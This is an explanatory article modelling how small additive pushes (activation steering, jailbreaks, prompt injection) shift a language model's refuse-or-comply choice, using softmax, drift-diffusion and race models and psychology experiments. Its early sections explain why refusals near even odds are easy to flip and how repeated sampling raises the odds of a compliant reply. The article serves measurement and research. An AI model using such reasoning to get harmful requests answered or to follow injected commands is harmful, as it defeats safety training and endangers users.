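# How small additive nudges tip language model decisions: evidence accumulation, steering, jailbreaks and prompt injection

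## How a language model chooses, and why a small push can change the choice

Evidence accumulation is a family of theories in psychology about how people and animals make quick choices. In these theories, a decider gathers evidence for the options over time and acts once the total reaches a threshold. A small push can tip the choice, for example by giving one option a head start or making the evidence for it arrive faster.

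Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make choices, such as whether to answer or refuse a request. An engineer can push a model toward one choice by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. An attacker can do so by rewording a request or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read. The psychological theories may help predict how far such a push moves the choice. A simple alternative is a single curve that follows from the arithmetic a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities. The curve is enough to explain why the same push can have almost no effect on the response to one request but reverse the response to another.

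### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and they can be any real number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit $u_i$ and divides the result by the sum over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one:

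$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. The logits of "all" and "the" differ by 0.3, which makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the" ($e^{0.3}$), whatever the logits of the other two words.

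The model produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again, repeating this until it produces a special token that ends the response. A reply of a few paragraphs therefore involves several hundred choices, each depending on the ones before it.

### Two responses and one number

Developers train models to refuse some requests. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, a model first learns to predict text from the web. Its developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, including polite refusals of illegal or dangerous requests, and after that on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. This training raises the probability that the model will refuse a harmful request, but compliance remains possible because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

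Suppose a request has only two possible outcomes, and the model complies with probability $p$ and refuses with probability $1-p$. The odds of complying are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds, $L$, are the natural logarithm of those odds. Zero means even chances, and a positive $L$ favours complying. Solving for $p$ gives the logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

It is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

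When the choice is between two single tokens, $L$ is the difference between their logits. For example, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether a given statement was something they would say, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, paired an answer that shows some trait with a matched answer that shows the opposite, and used the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds.

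Refusal is less simple than a choice between two tokens, because a model can word a refusal in many ways and can change course partway through. Still, at least in short replies, the opening words give most of the information about whether the model will refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the small open model Qwen2.5-7B always took its most probable token, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful requests began with the same four words of apology. The choice seems to be largely in place even before the reply begins. In all seven models tested, a simple classifier was applied to the network's state at the last token of the prompt. Given one request that the model would go on to refuse and one that it would not, the classifier ranked the refused one higher more than 99% of the time. Treating refusal as one early two-way choice is therefore a simplification,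 but a fairly safe one for short replies. Researchers often report the refusal margin, which is how far the scores for refusing exceed those for complying. In the two-token case, this is $L$ with its sign reversed.

### One push, three starting points

In the simplest case, a nudge adds a fixed amount to $L$. A nudge of 2 toward complying multiplies the odds of complying by $e^2$, about 7.4, wherever the model starts. How much the probability changes depends on the starting point.

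| Starting log-odds | Chance of complying before | Chance after adding 2 | Rise in percentage points | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 | Refusal, before and after |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 46 | Changes from refusal to compliance |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.75% | 1.6 | Compliance, before and after |

The difference comes from the slope of the logistic curve, which equals $p(1-p)$. A very small nudge of size $\delta$ therefore changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The slope peaks at 0.25, where the chances are even. It is still 0.20 at $L=-1$, but only 0.018 at $L=4$ and 0.0025 at $L=-6$, a hundredth of the peak. For a nudge as large as 2, the slope at the starting point is only a rough guide, because the curve bends. Estimating from the slope at $L=-6$ gives a rise of half a percentage point, a third of the true figure. A nudge of 2 has its largest effect,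 46 points, when it takes $L$ from −1 to 1, as in the middle row of the table.

This makes percentages a poor measure of how strong a push is. The same push can raise the chance of complying by 46 points in one model and only 1.6 points in another because the second model started further from even chances, not because it is harder to move. That starting distance does protect the second model, but another push of the same size would take it from −4 to −2 and raise its chance of complying from 1.8% to 12%.

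A rise from 0.25% to 1.8% also matters to someone who can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one compliant reply in a hundred attempts rises from 22% to 84%.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and the hard switch

A model still has to turn the probability $p$ into a reply. Most chatbots do this by sampling, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Under sampling, $p$ is the share of replies that would comply if someone sent the same request many times. Under greedy decoding, the model instead always takes the most probable token. With two options, this replaces the smooth curve with a step, so the model refuses whenever $L$ is below zero and complies whenever it is above. A nudge that moves $L$ from −6 to −4 then doesn't change the reply, but one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 changes a refusal to compliance every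 time, even though $p$ rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

Experimenters like greedy decoding because it removes chance, so any difference between two outputs comes from the push. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it for this reason when it pushed a model by adding a vector at the fortieth layer. The drawback is that a push slightly too weak to change the model's choice produces the same output as no push.

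A setting called temperature changes how steep the curve is, whereas a nudge changes the model's position on it. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so in a choice between two tokens $L$ becomes $L$ divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a starting value of −6 becomes −3, and the chance of complying rises from 0.25% to 4.7%. Temperatures below 1 make the curve steeper, and it approaches the greedy step as the temperature nears zero. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the leading word's probability rises from 44% at a temperature of 1 to 95% at 0.1.

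Measurements on refusals mostly fit this picture. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that their seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled replies at a temperature of 2. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the time. When the researchers drew ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of a non-refusal on each sample, about 57% would have produced at least one in ten samples. The comparison is rough because the 57% estimate includes garbled replies and the measured range does not, but it suggests that non-refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts.

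*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows the clustering more directly. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request twenty times per model (five random seeds at each of four temperatures). Another model labelled every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, the label changed across the twenty runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with fewer than sixteen of the twenty runs agreeing for 89% of them. None of the fifteen requests about self-harm had agreement that low. We would expect this difference if training has pushed $L$ far below zero for self-harm and left it near zero for copyright.

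Two of Larsen's results fit less neatly. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds, which a perfect step would not allow. Larsen attributes this partly to inconsistent labelling and partly to rounding differences in the graphics chips that run the models. Rounding differences are tiny nudges, so they can change the choice only where two tokens are almost tied. Full compliance was also lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, whereas the curve predicts that mostly refused requests should get more compliance as the temperature rises. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures produces less coherent replies, which fail to engage with the request. If so, these replies are a third outcome that the two-outcome picture leaves out.

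### Ways of pushing

A language model's network has layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University defines an activation vector as the network's state at a particular layer and position.

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. In a common recipe, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. They then multiply the resulting vector by a chosen strength and add it at one layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before rescaling, which is equivalent to adding to its logit. Real models behave approximately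 this way over a limited range of strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found that moderate steering shifts the log-odds roughly in proportion to its strength. Xu and colleagues found the same nearly linear relationship at small strengths, but the effect levelled off as strength increased. Strong steering also made the models' text less coherent and relevant.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It works through text alone, so its writer needs no access to the model's internals. One has to measure whether a given jailbreak adds a constant to $L$, as mild steering does.

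Jurafsky and Martin describe prompt injection as inserting malicious commands into a prompt or into data that the model reads. These commands compete with the user's instructions. The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call other programs, because following a malicious command may then cause harm beyond bad text, such as emptying a bank account.

Studies of both kinds of attack usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate averages over requests with very different starting log-odds. Under greedy decoding, a nudge of 2 flips only the requests whose log-odds were between −2 and 0. The rise in the success rate is therefore the share of test requests in that band, and the same nudge could produce a different rise on a different set of requests. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker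 gets. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which success grew predictably with the number of sampled attempts.

### What the curve leaves open

The logistic curve takes $L$ as given. It has no time variable, so it can't describe how $L$ builds up while a model reads a long prompt or reasons at length before answering, or whether a nudge applied at every step should have more effect than one applied once. Accumulation theories can represent both. In drift-diffusion models, evidence moves at some average rate, called the drift, toward one of two boundaries. In race models, evidence for each option accumulates separately, and the first option to reach its boundary is chosen.

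The accumulation account must correctly predict something that the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-L})$ alone does not, because extra parts can make a theory flexible enough to fit almost any set of results after the fact. An S-shaped response to a push is not evidence for accumulation, since softmax produces that shape whenever something adds steadily to the logits. For example, the account might predict that a nudge's effect grows with the number of reasoning steps, or that the outcome of a conflict between two instructions depends on more than the difference in their strengths.

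## Drift-diffusion and race models of a decision

The drift-diffusion model represents a choice between two options with a running total, $y$, which measures how far the evidence favours one option over the other. The total starts at $z$, between boundaries at 0 and $a$, and the first boundary it reaches determines the choice. In the examples below, reaching $a$ means complying with a request and reaching 0 means refusing it.

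In each short interval of time $dt$, the total changes by

$$dy = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here $v$ is the drift, and $s\,dW$ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2\,dt$. A simulation with $v=-1$, $s=1$ and time steps of 0.01 adds −0.01 to a running total at each step, plus a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. In a single step, the noise is typically about ten times as large as the drift. Over many steps, the drift adds up in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. After 100 units of time without boundaries, the drift would have moved the total by −100, and the noise would have a standard deviation of only 10.

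Decisions are slower but more consistent when the boundaries are farther apart. The total takes longer to reach either boundary, so the random movements have more time to cancel out and fewer decisions end at the boundary opposite to the drift.

A closed formula gives the chance of ending at the upper boundary:

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1-e^{-2vz/s^2}}{1-e^{-2va/s^2}}$$

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give an equivalent formula for boundaries at equal distances above and below zero. (Notation varies between papers. In theirs, $a$ is the drift and $z$ the boundary.) With no drift, the chance is simply $z/a$, so a total that starts three quarters of the way up ends at the top 75% of the time. If the total starts midway, the formula reduces to

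$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va/s^2}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with log-odds $L = va/s^2$. A drift-diffusion process and a softmax can therefore produce exactly the same choice rates. The difference is that the drift-diffusion model also predicts how long decisions take, using the same drift and boundaries. From a midway start, the mean decision time is

$$\frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{2s^2}\right)$$

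Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) use this link to test the model in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*. Unlike the logistic curve alone, the model predicts that when the evidence is just strong enough to make 75% of choices correct, the mean decision time will be 91% of what it would be with no useful evidence.

### Evidence as log-odds

The drift-diffusion model is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently in the 1940s. Suppose a bag contains either two-thirds red balls and one-third blue, or the reverse. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back, to find out which colour is more common. A red ball is twice as likely to be drawn from a mostly red bag as from a mostly blue one, so each red ball doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the log-odds.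 Each blue ball subtracts the same amount. Drawing continues until the total of these changes reaches an upper or lower limit. With limits of ln 16 and −ln 16, it stops when one colour leads by four balls. If the two kinds of bag were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of the leading colour are then 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance of being right.

In general, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of an observation $x_n$ under the two hypotheses, the running total is

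$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_2(x_n)}$$

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) shows that this random walk approaches the drift-diffusion model as the samples become more frequent. The test is optimal in that it needs the fewest observations on average among all procedures with the same error rates.

The test gives a starting-point bias a natural meaning. If the mostly red bag was four times as likely from the outset, the total should start at ln 4, as though two red balls had already appeared. A lead of two more reds is then enough to decide for red, whereas deciding for blue takes a lead of six. In the drift-diffusion model, when the drift is equally strong in either direction, the best head start is

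$$\frac{s^2}{2|v|}\ln(\text{prior odds})$$

With $|v|$ and $s$ both equal to 1, a head start of 0.5 corresponds to prior odds of $e$, or about 2.7 to 1.

A drift bias, by contrast, adds a constant to $v$, so its effect grows with every step. Bogacz and colleagues explain that when the strength of the evidence varies from one decision to the next, the best policy combines a drift bias with a head start. A slow decision is probably one where the evidence is weak, so the prior belief should count for more as time passes, even though this means counting the same belief repeatedly.

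### How far a push moves the choice

The table gives the chance that the decider complies with a request it would usually refuse. The noise $s$ is 1, the drift is −1, and the total starts midway between the boundaries unless it has a head start.

| Push toward complying | Boundaries 2 apart | Boundaries 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1.8% |
| Head start of 0.5 | 36% | 4.9% |
| Drift nudge of 0.5 | 27% | 12% |
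| Drift nudge of 1.5 | 73% | 88% |

Moving the boundaries apart reduces the effect of the head start from 24 percentage points to 3. It also reduces the effect of the mild drift nudge from 15 points to 10, but increases the effect of the large one from 61 to 86. The large nudge, 1.5, changes the drift from −1 to +0.5, so the evidence favours complying on average, and wider boundaries give that average more time to outweigh the noise. Waiting longer protects a decider against a push only while the drift still favours refusing. A nudge of exactly 1 would leave no drift, and the chance of complying would be 50% at either width.

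The mild nudge's effect is clearer in log-odds. From a midway start, a drift nudge of $\delta$ adds $\delta a/s^2$ to the log-odds, so a nudge of 0.5 adds 1 at the narrow setting and 2 at the wide one. It moves the percentage less at the wide setting only because the log-odds start at −4 there, rather than −2, and the logistic curve is flatter at that point. The head start adds 1.4 to the log-odds at the narrow setting and 1.04 at the wide one, and the amount it adds approaches 1 as the boundaries move further apart.

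If an experimenter makes a decider accumulate more evidence before choosing, the effect of a drift nudge on the log-odds should grow in proportion to the boundary distance, while the effect of a head start should stay about the same or shrink slightly. This prediction does not follow from the logistic curve alone.

The prediction assumes that the drift is the same in every decision. Psychologists often use an extended version of the model, developed by Roger Ratcliff, in which the drift and starting point vary between decisions. Suppose the drift has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. It is then positive in 16% of decisions, and widening the boundaries brings the compliance rate down toward 16% instead of zero. The mild nudge would raise that limit to 31% and the large one to 69%. Heathcote and Love (2012), in *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice*, point out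 that without such variation a cautious enough decider would never make a mistake, which is clearly false for many tasks. How much wider boundaries increase a nudge's effect therefore depends on how much of the noise occurs within a decision, where waiting can average it out, rather than between decisions.

### Telling a head start from a drift nudge

With the boundaries 2 apart, a head start of 0.37 raises the compliance rate from 12% to 27%, and so does a drift nudge of 0.5. An experimenter who recorded only the choices could not tell which had occurred, no matter how many trials they ran, because a single rate cannot determine two unknowns.

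Response times can separate them. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, use a conditional bias function, which is the share of biased choices at each response time. To estimate it, they sort the trials from fastest to slowest, divide them into five equal groups and calculate the share within each group. For the two pushes that both give 27% overall, the drift-diffusion equations give these shares of compliance among decisions ending at a particular time:

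| Decision time | With a head start of 0.37 | With a drift nudge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 27% |
| 1 | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |

A head start mostly affects fast decisions. The total starts closer to one boundary, so almost all of the very fastest decisions end there. If the total is still between the boundaries after a long time, its position hardly depends on where it started, and the share of compliance among these slow decisions falls back to 12%, the same as with no push.

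The drift nudge affects fast and slow decisions equally. From a midway start, every path to the upper boundary has a mirror image that reaches the lower boundary at the same moment. Without drift, the two paths are equally likely. A drift of $v$ makes every upward path $e^{va/s^2}$ times as likely as its mirror image, so the odds of complying are the same at every decision time. Urai and colleagues describe a drift bias as growing with elapsed time, which is true of the amount it has added to the total, but in this simple case the share of choices in the favored direction is the same for fast and slow decisions.

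The mirror argument also implies that correct and mistaken choices should take equally long. Heathcote and Love note that in experiments they often do not. The variation in Ratcliff's extended model can explain why. A starting point that varies between trials produces fast errors, when the total starts near the wrong boundary. A varying drift produces slow errors, because most errors occur when the drift is weak. Either kind of variation can tilt the conditional bias function even without a push, so the safest test is to compare pushed decisions with otherwise identical unpushed ones, or to fit the complete model to choices and times together. Urai and colleagues fitted versions with a starting-point bias, a drift bias or both, and checked which reproduced the observed function.

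### One accumulator per option

In the drift-diffusion model, anything that counts for complying automatically counts against refusing. A race model instead gives each option its own accumulator. Each total grows as

$$dy_i = v_i\,dt + s\,dW_i$$

with its own drift and noise, and the first to reach a boundary $b$ wins. The model can therefore handle any number of options. For option $i$ to win at time $t$, its accumulator must finish at $t$ and every rival must still be running. If $f_i(t)$ is the probability density of its finishing time and $F_j(t)$ is the chance that rival $j$ has finished by $t$, the probability that $i$ wins is

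$$P_i = \int_0^\infty f_i(t)\prod_{j\neq i}\left[1-F_j(t)\right]dt$$

Bogacz and colleagues show that this race cannot be rewritten as a drift-diffusion model. For two-way choices, it also takes longer on average than the drift-diffusion model to reach the same accuracy.

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, simplify the race by removing the noise within each decision. In their linear ballistic accumulator, each total rises in a straight line. Its starting point $z_i$ is a random value between 0 and some maximum $A$, with every value in the range equally likely, and its drift $d_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $v_i$ and standard deviation $s$. The time to reach the boundary is then just distance divided by speed:

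$$T_i = \frac{b-z_i}{d_i}$$

All the unpredictability comes from differences between one decision and the next.

To see how this differs from drift diffusion, suppose the total for complying starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.8 per unit of time, while the total for refusing starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.6.

| Boundary | Drifts (comply, refuse) | Time to comply | Time to refuse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
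| 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.50 | Comply |
| 2 | 1.8, 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | Refuse |

Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 gives the faster accumulator time to overcome the other's head start, much as in the drift-diffusion model. In the last row, both drifts have risen by 1 and the gap between them is still 0.2, but the winner changes because a faster race leaves less time to overcome a head start. In a drift-diffusion model whose drift is the difference between the two rates, adding the same amount to both would change nothing, just as adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If strengthening two opposing influences equally changes which one wins, that is evidence for something like a race, provided the change really was equal.

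The two models also disagree about what very high boundaries do. In the linear ballistic accumulator, as the boundary rises, the starting points matter less and less, until the accumulator with the larger drift almost always wins. The chance of complying then approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{v_{\text{comply}}-v_{\text{refuse}}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With mean drifts of 0.35 for complying and 0.65 for refusing, and $s=0.3$, this limit is 24%. A nudge of 0.15 to the drift for complying raises it to 36%, and no further increase in the boundary would make the nudge much more effective. In the drift-diffusion model with a fixed drift, the same nudge would keep gaining log-odds as the boundaries moved apart.

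Both models can fit ordinary choices and response times well, so a good fit is weak evidence for either. They can also support opposite conclusions about the same people. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, fitted both to one perceptual task. The drift-diffusion fits implied that people were least cautious when the task was hardest, whereas a linear ballistic accumulator fit implied that they were more cautious.

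### Leak and competition

Usher and McClelland's leaky competing accumulator, which they introduced in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), covers the ground between a race and drift diffusion. For two options, its linear form is

$$dy_1 = (-k y_1 - w y_2 + v_1)\,dt + s\,dW_1$$

$$dy_2 = (-k y_2 - w y_1 + v_2)\,dt + s\,dW_2$$

The leak, $k$, makes each total decay unless new evidence keeps arriving. The inhibition, $w$, makes each total push the other down. If both are zero, the equations describe an ordinary race. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the behaviour of the lead, $D=y_1-y_2$:

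$$dD = \left[(w-k)D + v_1 - v_2\right]dt + \text{noise}$$

When the leak and inhibition are equal, the term in $D$ vanishes and the lead drifts at a constant rate. If both are also large compared with the noise, the whole model closely approximates drift diffusion.

When the leak $k$ and the inhibition $w$ are unequal, the effect of a push depends on its timing. An initial lead of size $h$ contributes $he^{(w-k)t}$ to the lead at time $t$. If the leak exceeds the inhibition by 0.5, only 37% of the initial lead remains after 2 units of time, so late evidence has more influence than early evidence. If the inhibition exceeds the leak by 0.5, the initial lead grows to 2.7 times its size in the same time, so early evidence has more influence. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, call the first a recency effect and the second a primacy effect.

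Strong inhibition makes a head start harder to distinguish from a drift nudge. If an early lead reinforces itself, a head start can affect slow decisions as well as fast ones, and its conditional bias function may look more like that of a drift nudge. An experimenter can check for this by applying the same brief push early in some trials and late in others, with a fixed deadline for the choice. In a balanced accumulator, the early and late pushes should have the same effect.

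### Lowering a boundary and raising a baseline

Lowering an accumulator's boundary or raising its starting level makes it finish sooner. In a race model, changing either by the same amount has the same effect, because only the distance between the start and the boundary matters. If an accumulator starts at 0.2 and its boundary is at 1, lowering the boundary to 0.9 or raising the start to 0.3 leaves a distance of 0.7, so both changes produce the same choices and response times. *Consistent Implementation of Decisions in the Brain* (Marshall, Bogacz and Gilchrist, 2012) points out that the same reasoning applies to the linear ballistic accumulator.

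The equivalence fails in the drift-diffusion model because a single total lies between two boundaries, so moving its start closer to one moves it further from the other. Suppose harmful requests have a drift of −1 and harmless ones a drift of +1, with $s=1$ and the boundaries 2 apart. The decider then complies with 12% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones. Moving each boundary inward by 0.25 changes these figures to 18% and 82%, so the decider becomes less accurate on both kinds. Raising the starting point by 0.25 instead changes them to 21% and 94%, so the decider complies more often with both.

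Marshall and colleagues give two conditions for lowering the boundaries to be equivalent to raising the baseline: each option must have its own accumulator, and the equations must be linear. If the accumulators leak, extra activity at the start decays, so raising the baseline requires a constant extra input to both accumulators before and throughout the decision. With that input, the equivalence also holds in the linear leaky competing model.

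A drift-diffusion process can even satisfy both conditions if one builds it from two accumulators, one tracking the evidence for complying minus the evidence for refusing, and the other tracking the reverse. Raising both by the same amount is equivalent to moving the two boundaries inward, and favours neither option. The effect of "raising the baseline" thus depends on how a system implements the decision as well as on its outward behaviour. Where the two changes are equivalent, one cannot distinguish them from choices and times alone, but could by measuring the accumulator itself. Its level at the moment of choice is lower than before if the boundary has fallen, and unchanged if the baseline has risen.

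### Signal detection theory

When only the choices are available, researchers can use signal detection theory, which in effect compares a single reading of the evidence with a cut-off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that accuracy depends on how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the world and how readily the decider gives each answer. Researchers can measure these separately, as discriminability and criterion, but they need two kinds of case to do so, such as harmful and harmless requests. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, say that the theory can apply to any area of psychology where someone must tell two types of stimulus apart.

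Let refusing be the "yes" answer. The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the decider refuses, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Discriminability and criterion are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(FA)\right]$$

Here $z(\cdot)$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, and is unrelated to the starting point $z$ above. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A positive $c$ means that the decider needs more evidence before refusing, and a negative $c$ means that it needs less.

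WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, uses a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% as an example. The corresponding values of $z$ are 1.28 and −0.52, so $d'$ is 1.81 and $c$ is −0.38. Applied to refusals, these figures would describe a decider that distinguishes the two kinds of request fairly well but leans toward refusing. Now suppose that a push reduces refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 70%. What this means depends on the harmless ones:

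| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After, if only the criterion changes | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| After, if harmless refusals stay the same | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

A study that tested only harmful requests would record the same 20-point fall in refusals for the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, the decider has become more likely to comply with any request. In the bottom row, it has also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If either refusal rate is exactly 0% or 100%, $z$ is infinite, so researchers must adjust the rate slightly or use harder cases.

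In the drift-diffusion model with harmful and harmless requests, $d'$ and $c$ also distinguish the two changes. Moving the boundaries inward lowers $d'$ from 2.36 to 1.81 and leaves $c$ at zero. Raising the starting point increases $c$ from 0 to 0.35 and barely changes $d'$, which falls to 2.33.

But they cannot distinguish a head start from a drift nudge at a single moment. If a decider accumulates evidence for a fixed time $T$ and then chooses according to which side of the midpoint the total is on, $d'$ is $2|v|\sqrt{T}/s$, so it doubles when the time quadruples. A head start of $h$ toward complying adds $h/(s\sqrt{T})$ to the criterion for refusing, $c$, while a drift nudge of $\delta$ adds $\delta\sqrt{T}/s$, and neither changes $d'$. With $s=1$ and $h=\delta=0.5$, each raises $c$ by 0.5 when $T$ is 1. When $T$ is 4, the head start raises it by 0.25 and the drift nudge by 1.

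## What experiments on people found about bias and thresholds

Psychologists have influenced people's choices in many ways, such as paying more for one answer, announcing that one answer is more likely, or asking people to be careful. To find out which model parameter each influence changes, they have each person make hundreds of quick choices, then fit an accumulation model to the answers and response times together. In many of these experiments, the person watches a cloud of dots on a screen and says whether it is moving left or right. Some of the dots move together in that direction and the rest move at random, so the evidence is weaker when fewer dots move together.

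### How far apart people set the boundaries

How far apart the boundaries should be depends on what the extra time for a more accurate decision costs. Suppose someone has a fixed period in which to earn a reward for each correct answer, and must wait after every answer for the next stimulus. Holmes and Cohen (2014), in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, give the condition for earning the most reward per unit of time. If the drift and the noise are both 1, the best distance $a$ between the boundaries satisfies

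$$e^a + a = 1 + 2D$$

where $D$ is the part of each trial that doesn't go into deciding, including the wait and the time it takes to see the stimulus and press a button. When $D$ is 1, the best distance is 0.79, and the person should answer wrongly 31% of the time. When $D$ is 5, the best distance is 2.18, with 10% errors. If every trial involves a long wait anyway, a hasty answer saves only a small share of the time, so it pays to take more care.

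Patrick Simen and colleagues tested this prediction in 2009. According to Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer's *Learning to maximize reward rate* (2014), people judged the direction of moving dots in four-minute blocks, and the wait between trials varied from block to block. After extensive training, they set their boundaries close to the best values. When the team made one direction more likely or better paid, the results also fitted the prediction that the starting point should move toward that direction. These results are group averages. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* notes that the match was close only for long waits, and that people were still somewhat too cautious.

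Holmes and Cohen review two similar experiments with 80 people in total, in which only the top 30% of earners came close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. Most people took longer than they should have, and were more accurate than they needed to be. *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2011) found that people strongly preferred accuracy at first, but much less so with experience. Being too cautious also loses little reward. In the example with $D=5$, setting the boundaries 25% too far apart loses 1.0% of the reward, while setting them 25% too close together loses 1.5%. People may not find it worth the effort to do better.

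Changing the stakes can affect drift as well as boundaries, and rewards and penalties can have different effects. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger rewards raised people's drift and lowered their boundaries, whereas larger penalties raised their boundaries.

### Likely answers and well-paid answers

Experiments have traditionally found that when the experimenter favours one answer, people give that answer a head start. In *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* (Mulder, Boekel and colleagues, 2013), 16 people judged which way dots were moving, with the difficulty set for 80% accuracy. Before some trials, an arrow pointed left or right. In one condition, the dots moved in the arrow's direction 80% of the time. In the other, both directions were equally likely, but a correct answer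 earned eight points if the dots moved with the arrow and two if they moved against it. Both kinds of arrow led people to choose the indicated direction more often and more quickly.

The researchers measured this bias with a drift-diffusion model in which the arrow could move only the starting point, so the fit can't rule out a drift bias. But Mulder and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the same experiment had traced the effect mainly to the starting point. They also found that the two kinds of arrow seem to act through different mechanisms. The strength of a nerve connection between a value-related area at the front of the brain and the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep inside it, predicted how far payoff arrows moved a person's starting point but not how far probability arrows did.

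Someone who followed the probability arrow and ignored the dots would have been right 80% of the time, as often as someone who watched the dots without an arrow. If people sometimes ignored the dots, they would have guessed quickly and in the arrow's direction, which is also the pattern a head start produces.

*Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* reached a different answer with a similar task. A model in which probability cues changed the drift was more plausible than one in which they changed the starting point, and a model with both changes was the most plausible. The paper suggests that the disagreement may come from how the models were fitted, since Mulder's model allowed for random variation from trial to trial.

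Puri, Hinder and Heathcote (2023), in *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?*, used a race model and took more precautions against guessing. They showed 21 younger and 20 older adults a cue that an arrow would point left, or right, with 70% probability. People pressed the matching button when the arrow appeared. On a few trials no arrow came, and people correctly held back on 95% of them, so they were not just acting on the cue. The researchers also discarded the fastest responses.

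In their model, the left and right responses each had their own boundary, drift and non-decision time, which covers seeing the stimulus and making the movement. The researchers fitted seven versions, each letting the cue affect a different combination of the three. Among the versions where the cue affected only one, changing the boundaries gave the best fit and changing the drifts gave the worst. This was true in both age groups, whether the cue stayed the same for a whole block or changed from trial to trial. For younger adults with a constant cue, the boundary was 0.95 for the likely response and 1.18 for the unlikely one, and the non-decision times were 167 and 176 milliseconds, respectively.

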